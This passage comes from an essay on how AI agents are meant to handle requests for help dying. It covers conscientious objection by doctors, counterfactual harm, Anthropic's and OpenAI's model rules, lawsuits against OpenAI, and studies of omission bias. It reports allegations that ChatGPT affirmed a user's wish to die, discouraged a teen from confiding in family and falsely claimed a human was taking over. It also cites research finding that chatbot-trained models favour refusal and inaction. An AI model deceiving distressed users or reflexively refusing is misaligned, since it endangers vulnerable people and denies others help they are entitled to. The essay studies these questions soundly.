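Doctors who object to a lawful procedure face a similar choice about what to do after saying no. In the UK, the General Medical Council lets them decline, but they must tell the patient that she can see another doctor and make sure she knows enough to do so. Ontario's medical regulator goes further and requires an objecting doctor to make an "effective referral", in good faith, to someone who is available and doesn't object. By contrast, the 2017 assisted dying law in the Australian state of Victoria allowed objectors to withhold even information.

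A group of Christian doctors challenged Ontario's rule, arguing that a doctor who believes assisted dying is killing can't in good conscience arrange for a colleague to do it. In 2019 the province's Court of Appeal accepted that the rule limited their religious freedom but upheld it, because patients who are ill and frightened often depend on their doctor to find care at all.

The doctors had a point about complicity. A referral is a form of enabling because it supplies a condition for the death, and someone who thinks the death is a grave wrong can't dismiss that. But a doctor who refuses to refer uses a position the public has granted her to make it harder for the patient to get help from others, as well as withholding her own. The fairest compromise may be to require doctors to tell patients about a central service they can contact themselves. This burdens the doctor's conscience less,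 though it doesn't help a patient who is too ill to call.

The usual reason for letting a doctor withhold a referral, that she has to live with what she has done, probably doesn't apply to an AI agent. The agent's developer may have moral objections, but a company that sells an assistant for managing someone's whole correspondence has put itself in much the same position as a family doctor. Ruth depends on her agent at least as much as most patients depend on their doctors.

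However, a referral in Ontario's sense would be dangerous coming from an agent that can't tell Ruth from the nineteen-year-old, because giving both of them the address of a willing provider would help him towards an assisted death. The agent can avoid this by referring both to someone who can tell them apart. Ruth's own doctor can discuss her application or tell her who will, and a doctor who sees the nineteen-year-old can recognise a crisis. The agent might tell Ruth plainly that it won't send the form, offer to book the appointment for tomorrow, and ask whether she is safe tonight. Doing the same for the nineteen-year-old would give him time in which his wish may fade, though this approach would delay Ruth by a day or two.

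### Whether a refusal can harm

The downside for Ruth raises the question of whether refusing can itself be a harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm precisely enough to calculate it. The paper starts from a common view in philosophy that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. It then compares the action with a specific default action, because what would have happened otherwise depends on what we assume the agent would have done instead.

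For a single known outcome, the definition is:

Harm = max(0, value under the default action − value of what actually happened)

If several things could have happened under the default, one averages over them, weighting each by its probability given what is known about the actual case. Benefit is calculated the same way, with the two values swapped. Taking the maximum prevents gains in one possible case from cancelling losses in another.

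Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. A program that compared only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while that of the first is zero.

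To apply the definition to Ruth, I assign a value of 0 to an assisted death now and −3 to her remaining months, since she considers them worse than death. For the nineteen-year-old, I assign 0 to death and 50 to his remaining life. One possible default is that no AI agent exists, in which case I assume both live on. Another is a willing helper who gives whatever help people ask for, in which case both die.

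| What the agent does | Harm if the default is no AI | Harm if the default is a willing helper |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses Ruth | 0 | 3 |
| Helps Ruth | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses the nineteen-year-old | 0 | 0 |
| Helps the nineteen-year-old | 50 | 0 |

Refusing Ruth is harmless when measured against one default and harmful when measured against the other, although she goes through the same months either way. Intervening can leave her worse off than she would be under either default. If an ambulance crew arrives at her door and she stops trusting her agent, her remaining months might be worth −4, which is a harm of 1 even compared with having no AI.

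The zero in the last row is alarming because it means that if we compare the agent with a willing helper and it behaves exactly like one, it counts as doing no harm, even when it helps a teenager in crisis to die. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) raises this objection with a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm, which seems plainly false. Richens and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and answer that we should then compare the drug with no treatment. That gives the right result, but only because whoever chose the comparison already knew what the result should be.

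Changing the default can also reverse what a cautious agent does. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent subtract a penalty for harm from the value of each outcome, so that it won't trade a harm to one person for an equal benefit to another. Suppose twenty people like Ruth and one like the nineteen-year-old write to an agent that can't tell them apart, and the penalty equals the harm.

- With no AI as the default, refusing everyone scores −10, because twenty people live through months worth −3 and one keeps a life worth 50. Helping everyone scores −50, all of it the penalty for the harm to him. The agent refuses.
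- With a willing helper as the default, refusing everyone scores −70, because the agent now also pays a penalty of 60 for the harm to the twenty. Helping everyone scores 0. The agent helps.

The two calculations differ only in the default. The same people live or die in both, and the agent is equally averse to harm. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its agent puts avoiding harm first without having made the most important decision, which is what default to use.

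Richens and colleagues tie the choice of default to what people owe one another. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but she does harm him if she works in a golf shop and withholds a set he has paid for. Similarly, a passing stranger who leaves a patient untreated fails to benefit him, while a doctor who had a duty to treat him does him harm. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about tipping. A waiter who gets no tip has a complaint in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

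On this approach, refusing Ruth harms her only if somebody owes her the help. *The Philosopher's Brief* gave patients at most a right to a willing helper, which suggests that a refusal normally just fails to benefit her. A developer can change this through what it promises, or if its product replaces people who might have helped. Suppose Ruth gave up a human carer when she got the agent, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the carer would have sent the form. Even if the default is that she has no AI, the expected harm of refusing her is then 0.4 × 3, or 1.2.

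A further difficulty arises if another program really would have given the nineteen-year-old the same help a minute later. He would then have died even if this agent had refused, so a simple comparison finds no harm in helping him. Richens and colleagues address this by holding the backup's behavior fixed. In their example, Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so. To measure what Alice did to him directly, they compare it with a world in which she leaves him alone and Eve still doesn't rob him. Similarly, one can compare the agent's help with a world in which it refuses and the other program still doesn't help, so that the agent gets no credit for preventing the other program from acting.

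None of this shows whether death is bad for Ruth. I put her remaining months at −3 because that is how she judges them. If good palliative care would have made them worth 2, helping her die would be a harm of 2 compared with what would have happened without the AI. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected, but that doesn't settle the question either. The nineteen-year-old might rate his own future at −10 tonight, and his death would then count as a benefit.

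Beckers and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. They think people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanizing him disagree about the right default. But that can't be all they disagree about, because the definition also requires that some alternative would have left the patient better off. If death is better for him than anything else the doctor could do, ending his life does no harm on this definition, however high the default is. People who think it does harm him must believe that a better alternative exists, or that his life has a value this kind of calculation leaves out.

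### How Anthropic's rules treat refusing and intervening

Developers have to choose defaults, and two of the largest have published theirs. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, treats direct harm as worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice. It also holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts without instructions. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

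Sending Ruth's form falls on the more lenient side of both distinctions, since she asked for it and others must still decide. The form still matters at least as much as calling an ambulance against her wishes, because a wrongful death is far worse than an unwanted ambulance. But calling the ambulance falls on the stricter side of both distinctions, so Claude needs a positive reason to intervene and can't treat intervening as the cautious choice. Anthropic also asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, and thinks Claude's role should limit such interventions.

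The distinction is sharpest in the short list of things Claude must never do, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. These bans restrict Claude's own conduct and don't oblige it to stop others from doing the same things. Claude can therefore always obey all of them by refusing. Helping an individual to die is not on the list, so Anthropic leaves it to Claude's judgment and the company's more specific policies.

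Outside that list, Anthropic holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the risks of excessive caution are as real to it as the risks of harm. It worries about a rule that would make Claude recommend professional help in every emotional conversation. If Claude learned to do this even when it wasn't in the person's interest, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Ruth might feel that Claude was protecting itself in this way if she asked a question about her application and received only a telephone number.

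Anthropic's rules are strictest about passivity. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, and Anthropic gives "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people" as an example of an instruction that Claude should simply follow. But Claude must still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and must point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. An agent that silently let Ruth's deadline pass would break the first requirement, whatever the business had told it.

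Anthropic's principles can support different answers to the request itself. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and Anthropic thinks it should generally lean towards autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only the person who wants to do it. Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing, not just their immediate wishes. The second principle clearly matters more for the nineteen-year-old. Ruth has little time left, and someone could appeal to both principles on her behalf. However, Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbade customers to use its models to facilitate suicide. Whether that covers a form for a lawful assisted death depends on whether such a death is a suicide, and experts on suicide prevention disagree about that.

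Anthropic says Claude should stop what it is doing if the company tells it to, even if Claude disagrees, because stopping is rarely harmful and people need to be able to correct a faulty model. This reasoning is sound for a chatbot, but stopping an agent that has been monitoring Daniel's breathing could kill him, so whoever stops it needs another way to monitor him.

### How OpenAI's rules differ

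In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models not to encourage self-harm or give advice or instructions on it. They were to make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources when danger seemed imminent. They were not to change the subject, leave the conversation, or claim that they could act in the real world. These rules combined a refusal to help with a ban on staying passive. They also assumed that the model could not intervene, an assumption that suits a chatbot better than an agent with access to someone's telephone.

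In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged them similar in philosophy and practice, and observed that the five values often conflict. Ruth's request is an example, since faithfulness to her intent and respect for her agency favour helping her, while minimising harm favours refusing if death would harm her.

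OpenAI's new guidance on reflection may matter more for Ruth than the list of values. Under it, a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time for thought, and raise those considerations with the user. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. An agent that expected Ruth to change her mind could therefore tell her why, but could not cancel her appointment. If her letters suggested that she would later ask for something, the agent could not do it before she asked.

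The revision also bars models from getting round a prohibition by delegating the task. An agent that may not help someone die can't pass the request to another program that will. The referral to Ruth's doctor doesn't break this rule, because the doctor would decide for herself whether Ruth should have what she asked for, whereas the other program would simply carry out the forbidden task.

OpenAI is also wary of models that set out to do good on their own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's purpose, not as a goal for models to pursue autonomously. This counts against an agent that looks for lives to save without instructions. It need not prevent an agent from calling for help when a user collapses, if the user or the developer has told it to.

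For users aged 13 to 17, however, safety comes before every other objective, including freedom, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*, a report on changes made in December 2025. ChatGPT should encourage these users to turn to trusted adults, and OpenAI has begun estimating users' ages from cues in their conversations. Age is a crude boundary for this purpose, because the nineteen-year-old counts as an adult but needs protection as much as he would have at seventeen.

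Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised guidelines, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI describes working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, and reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards. That is a large improvement, but 20 to 35 per cent of the earlier failures remained.

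### What families allege against OpenAI

Families who have sued OpenAI say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged someone to die, and that it failed to stop the person or alert anyone. These two complaints correspond roughly to helping to die and letting die, and they face different legal obstacles.

The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his death. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody ended the conversations or told his parents. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, then replaced that rule in 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation.

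OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, that he had got round its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he had been at risk for years before he used the product. This mostly answers the complaint that ChatGPT helped him to die. If ChatGPT did detect the danger a hundred times, the lack of any intervention after the first ten is harder to explain.

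Zane Shamblin was twenty-three when he died in Texas in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT affirmed his intention to die over several hours on the night he died and gave him a crisis line number only late in the conversation. They also allege that it told him a human was taking over, which was not true. If it did, that was worse than staying passive, since someone who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said it was reviewing the claims, and pointed to improvements it had made with mental health experts.

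A company accused of helping someone to die can argue that the person's own act caused the death, as the House of Lords held in the case of the drug supplier. That argument is weakest here because it requires a free and informed choice, and the families describe people who were young or in crisis and whose thinking the chatbot had helped to shape.

The complaint about failing to alert anyone raises the question of whether there was a duty to do so, and older Californian cases are not encouraging for the families. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to send him to a psychiatrist. The judges feared that such a duty would deter people from seeking counselling, in case what they said got them committed to hospital. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a Californian appeal court held that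 even a psychiatrist has no duty to warn a suicidal patient's parents, though he may have to take other precautions.

But OpenAI differs from a pastor because it designed a commercial product, and manufacturers owe their customers reasonable care in design. The families can therefore argue that a chatbot that detects a crisis and does nothing is defective, without claiming that every listener must raise the alarm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue similar claims against Character.AI, another chatbot company, over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on causation.

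Even if the families win, their cases won't settle what should happen when someone like Ruth makes a considered request. A court can hold a company liable for encouraging a sixteen-year-old in crisis without deciding whether a competent adult may have help with a lawful application. The important differences are whether the person can decide and whether the wish is settled. Adulthood alone is not enough, as Zane Shamblin's case shows. These lawsuits are about people who, according to their families, needed protection.

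The remedies the Shamblins seek could still affect Ruth. They want a court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide and report users who express suicidal thoughts to their emergency contacts. The first measure conflicts with OpenAI's rule against leaving such conversations, and with Saltz and Leibowicz's warning that cutting someone off may itself do harm. The second would apply to Ruth each time she mentioned her application. If an automatic report led to a police visit or made her lose a place at the clinic, she might have a complaint of her own. A court designing a remedy for people in crisis should at least consider how it would work for her.

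California has a more modest law for companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, humanlike relationships. Since January 2026, it has required their operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring the user to a crisis service. The law leaves it to the user to decide whether to contact the service.

### Alerts to people the user trusts

An agent could alert a friend or relative instead of the police. This is often gentler, and a daughter may know at once whether a message is alarming or just how Ruth usually talks. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private, and that it was exploring ways for users to name an emergency contact. The next month it began notifying parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. A small team of people reviews signs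 of acute distress before the company sends a notice.

The privacy objection is strongest for adults who have not agreed to let the agent contact anyone. A man who tells an agent that he wants to die may not want his mother to know. He may be hiding from her that he is gay, or she may be the reason for his distress. If Ruth's agent chose the relative who wrote to her most often, it might pick the nephew who stands to inherit her house. If an agent guesses wrong about whom a person trusts, even a well-meant message can do serious harm, and it can't be taken back.

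Asking users in advance removes much of this objection. While well, a person can name a contact, decide what should trigger a message, and limit what the message reveals. "Please ring Ruth tonight" may be enough to get her daughter to call, without revealing what Ruth wrote. Ruth's family has known about her wish for seven months, so she might ask the agent not to alert them about her application, but to alert them if it finds her suddenly confused or frightened.

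The difficult case is when a person changes the instruction during a crisis. Suppose that in a good month the nineteen-year-old tells the agent to alert his sister even if he later objects, and then one night he tells it not to. Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI's revised rules treat a user who asks for help resisting sweets and later orders a cake. The agent should remind the user of the earlier instruction, but follow the later one if the user expressly overrides the first. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than these rules allow.

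He seems right, at least about alerts. A person who reverses an instruction about dessert is as competent as when he gave it, and little is at stake. In a suicidal crisis, the later instruction may come from the state of mind that the earlier one was meant to guard against. A developer could let users choose a contact whom they can remove only after a delay of, say, three days, much longer than most episodes of acute suicidal thinking. The user would know about the delay when he chose the contact, so the agent would be keeping a promise to him when it wrote to his sister.

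The same delay would be wrong for a decision to refuse treatment, or for Ruth's wish to keep her application private, because neither is an instruction she gave to protect herself from a passing state of mind. If a person has named nobody, the agent can still offer to ring a friend or a crisis line while the person stays in the conversation. Many people who would resent a secret alert may accept an open offer. If the person refuses and seems about to act, the agent has to choose between breaking a confidence and risking a death that an hour's delay might prevent. A false alarm can humiliate the person and make him lose trust in the agent, but he would still be alive. That justifies an exception to confidentiality when the danger is immediate, provided the developer has told users about it before they confide anything.

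## How people and language models judge acts and omissions

If Daniel collapses and his agent calls nobody, people may blame the agent more than they would blame a neighbour who also called nobody. Psychologists study such differences by giving people the same story with either a human or a machine. Other researchers give language models moral dilemmas to see whether the models favour inaction.

### Blame for a robot that does nothing

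The early experiments used versions of the trolley problem. In Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save four, or do nothing and let the four die. People blamed the human more for acting and the robot more for not acting. The pattern appeared in only two of the three studies, and only for robots that looked mechanical. In 2021 Komatsu and colleagues found that Japanese participants also judged a robot more harshly than a human for not acting.

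*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) extended the question to advice. Robots that recommended inaction received an average blame score of 5.26, compared with 3.39 for humans who gave the same advice. When the advice was to act, robots scored 4.16 and humans 3.30, but the data did not clearly show a real difference. The data were also inconclusive on whether people blame a robot adviser more for recommending inaction than for recommending action.

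These results could reflect a preference for robots that act or for robots that save more people. The two preferences look the same in a standard trolley case, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* points out, because the person who acts also saves the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* separated them by removing the option of doing nothing. Its rescuer had to save either one innocent person or two people who had caused the accident. Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people thought better of a robot that saved the innocent person, so they don't always want robots to save the most lives.

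Calling a nurse for Daniel sacrifices nobody, so his agent would have less excuse for doing nothing than any robot in these dilemmas.

### A machine that switches off life support

When acting ends a life rather than saving several, people judge machines more harshly than humans for acting. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. Most of the experiments were about a patient in a coma.

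In the first, 628 English speakers read a story set in 2051 about Andy, who has been unconscious for five years after a traffic accident. Either a senior doctor or an advanced AI concludes that Andy will probably never wake up, and then either switches off his ventilator or leaves it on. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with six statements about the decision, such as that whoever carried it out "did what was right".

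Approval was 0.76 points higher for the human than for the AI when the ventilator was switched off, but did not differ significantly when it was left on. A repeat with 301 Czech speakers produced a gap of 0.52 points for switching it off and again no significant difference for leaving it on. On average, both groups approved more of switching the ventilator off than of leaving it on, so they were not objecting to Andy's death itself.

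Having a human make the final decision did not restore approval. In two further experiments, with 285 Finnish speakers and 401 English speakers, one party recommended switching off the ventilator and another decided. When an AI made the recommendation, approval was 0.57 points lower among the Finnish speakers and 0.77 points lower among the English speakers than when both parties were human. Both figures include cases in which a human doctor reviewed the AI's advice and made the decision. A larger experiment with 1,154 people tested every combination of human and machine. Approval of switching off the ventilator was 0.63 points lower when both parties were machines than when both were human, while approval of leaving it on hardly changed.

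Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may be weighing two possible mistakes. A doctor who wrongly keeps Andy on the ventilator can still switch it off next month, but one who wrongly switches it off has ended Andy's chance of waking up. Someone who trusts a machine's prognosis less than a doctor's therefore has a reason to want the machine to keep the ventilator on. An agent has much the same reason to refuse a request when it can't tell whether the person is in crisis.

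### When the patient asks to die

The experiment closest to Ruth's case had 830 participants. They read about an elderly, terminally ill patient who is conscious, feels that he is suffocating, and repeatedly tells his doctor that he does not want to suffer any more. The doctor is either a human called Roger or a robot called Roger-X, and does one of four things:

- withholds a respirator;
- provides a respirator and later removes it;
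- relieves the pain with a dangerous treatment, which kills the patient as a side effect;
- carries out a medically assisted death.

According to the paper's abstract, the gap between humans and machines disappeared when doctors performed active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. The University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), reports the same result when a conscious patient asked for a lethal injection.

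The detailed results contradict this. Across the four cases, approval was 0.43 points higher for the human doctor. The gap was statistically significant in three of them, including the medically assisted death, but not for removing the respirator, where it was 0.29 points.

Even that exception is doubtful. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the respirator case ran from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the average for all four cases. Showing that the gap depends on what the doctor does requires showing that the gaps differ from one another. Laakasuo and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference.

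The experiment also gives only weak evidence that people distinguish between acting and not acting when a patient has asked to die. Approval did not differ significantly between the four kinds of treatment on the planned six-statement scale. Laakasuo and colleagues then dropped one statement because it behaved differently from the rest. On the remaining five, people approved slightly less of removing the respirator and of the medically assisted death than of the other two treatments. The kind of treatment explained about 1 per cent of the variation in approval.

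The experiment also cannot show what effect the request itself has, because every patient in it made one. Andy made no request, but unlike Roger's patient, he was also unconscious, not terminally ill and not visibly suffering. If the gap between humans and machines really did close for Roger's patient, any of these differences could be the reason.

A better experiment would keep the patient unconscious in every story. In half of the stories, he would have asked in writing before his accident not to be kept alive in such a state, and in the other half he would have left no instructions. The doctor would be either a human or an AI, and would either stop treatment or end the patient's life directly. Comparing the eight versions would show whether a request narrows the difference in how people judge killing and letting die, and whether it does so for AI doctors as well as human ones.

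A 2023 study by Feltz, cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, already provides some evidence about how people judge human doctors. It found that once a death was voluntary, other factors, such as the type of euthanasia, made little difference to people's judgments. We would expect this result if ordinary people thought, as Foot did, that a sincere request removes the main objection to killing.

### How much competence and explanations account for

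Laakasuo and colleagues tested two reasons why people might think less of a machine's decision. In one experiment, 1,089 participants were told that the human or robot doctor either worked very precisely and was praised by colleagues or constantly made mistakes. When both doctors were highly competent, people approved about equally of the human and the robot switching off the ventilator (a gap of 0.15 points). But their approval of leaving it on differed by 0.47 points, while the first experiments had found no gap for that decision.

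The information about competence seems to have moved the gap to the other decision instead of closing it. Competence and whether the doctor was a human or a robot each explained about 2 per cent of the variation in approval. Doubts about a machine's ability probably explain some of the preference for the human, but people still preferred the human overall after learning how good each doctor was.

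The other experiment tested the effect of explanations. All 1,097 participants read about an AI that switched off the ventilator. In some versions the AI could explain how its algorithm reached decisions, and in others it said that the process was hard to explain. Its past accuracy varied between 77 and 97 per cent. An explainable algorithm raised approval by 0.21 points, about as much as 12 extra percentage points of accuracy would have, and accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in approval. Because no version had a human doctor, the experiment can't show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from poor explanations.

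Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered predictions for all eight experiments, but none held consistently, so they ask readers to treat the work as exploratory. The best-supported result is that people in several countries approved less of a machine ending an unconscious patient's life than of a doctor doing so. A developer can learn little from this about Ruth's case, because she is awake and making the request herself.

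### Language models that prefer inaction

Omission bias is psychologists' term for judging harm done by acting more severely than equal harm that results from not acting. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and found a stronger preference for inaction in the models. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

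404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example from the questions about helping others, in which someone hates a job that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none, as with staying in the job.

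The models also tended to answer "no". When people were asked whether it was wrong to do something and then whether it was wrong not to do it, their answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A person who asked such a model for advice could get the opposite recommendation by reversing the question.

Both biases seem to come from the training that makes a model into a chatbot. When Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, the chatbot version showed both strongly, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. A company that trains its model on those ratings may even be creating the biases, since a cautious answer can look good when rated on its own.

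Newer models have replaced all those in that study. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's is Claude Fable 5.2. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published results for thirteen models, including some newer ones but neither of these two.

Lee and colleagues put each dilemma to a model in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the model is asked whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model is asked whether to stop them. A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and one that favours leaving the deer alive should answer "no" and then "yes". They count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model has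 favoured inaction whatever happens to the deer, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
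| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

GPT-4o has the lowest rate of omission bias here, although it was one of the four models in the earlier study, so the result depends on which dilemmas are used. Lee and colleagues chose hard dilemmas. They had a model answer 657 dilemmas from the standpoint of five ethical theories and kept the 218 on which the theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. For the eight models in their main comparison, the average rate of omission bias was 30 per cent on those dilemmas and 17 per cent on a random sample of the whole set.

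The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When Lee and colleagues let the eight models reason step by step, omission bias fell from 30 to 14 per cent, but action bias rose from 6 to 14 per cent, so some of the improvement was a shift to the opposite bias. When the models had to give a tentative answer, then the best case against it, then a final answer, omission bias rose to 40 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has answered "no", its later reasoning tends to support that answer.

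Another weakness of the test is that inaction always corresponds to the word "no", so a model that merely tends to say "no" would get the same score as one that favours inaction. Cheung and colleagues had varied their wording to tell these tendencies apart, and found both. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also report that models' answers are highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

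### Why "no" twice may be the right answer

Ruth's agent could face the same two versions of the choice about her application. In one, the application goes to the clinic only if the agent sends it, and in the other it goes tonight unless the agent cancels it. An agent that does nothing in both would count as biased, because the clinic would receive the application in only one of them.

But both answers may be right, since most reasons for refusing to help Ruth are not reasons to stop her. The answers look inconsistent only if the outcome is all that matters, and people who distinguish killing from letting die, or assisting from not preventing, deny that it is. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

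Answering "no" twice would be much harder to defend for the nineteen-year-old in crisis, because concern for his welfare counts against letting the form go out as well as against sending it. A good agent might therefore answer "no" twice for Ruth but not for him, and a single bias rate would hide the difference. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

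These tests also leave out most of what an agent can do. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered. When a model declined to take a position, the researchers sent a follow-up requiring it to choose. This made its answers comparable with people's, but someone who asks for help to die needs to know when the agent will decline and what it will offer instead. In the assisted suicide dilemma, too, the model judged someone else's decision rather than responding to a request for help to die.

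### From judgments to what is right

Even if most people disapprove of a machine that switches off a ventilator, the machine may not be acting wrongly. Their disapproval may depend on a factual belief, such as that machines make worse prognoses than doctors, which could become false as machines improve. They may also object to giving a machine authority over life and death, however accurate it is. The experiment on competence suggests that both contribute to people's reactions.

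Psychology can also weaken the case for a moral distinction by showing that people apply it erratically. Colombo (2024) argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is best understood as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives quick, sensible judgments but can go wrong when a case is unfamiliar, underdescribed or controversial. A request to an AI agent for help in dying is often all three, so first reactions to it deserve little weight. However, a shortcut that misleads people in strange cases may still reflect a real moral difference in ordinary ones, and Foot and Quinn gave reasons for the distinction that do not depend on anyone's reaction to Ruth's case.

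People's classifications are no more reliable as a starting point. In the experiment by Barry and colleagues, fewer participants chose the word "enabling" when the man who removed the rock knew that someone would be hurt. The blog Philosophy by the Way (2017) concludes from the experiment that enabling harm is a moral category of its own. But if participants partly decided how bad the man's conduct was and then picked a word to match, their choice of word isn't independent evidence of how bad it was.

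Language models' answers add little to this, because the models learned from human writing and people's ratings. When a model's answer matches the public view that a doctor should not switch off a ventilator, it may only be repeating that view.

Public attitudes carry some moral weight if Woollard is right that people will partly have to negotiate how the constraints on doing harm apply to machines. What people expect and would accept from a household agent would then help determine what its makers owe them. But to reach such an agreement, people would need to discuss the matter and have some experience of the machines, and the participants who judged Andy's doctor had done neither. The English speakers in the first experiment finished the whole survey in about four minutes.
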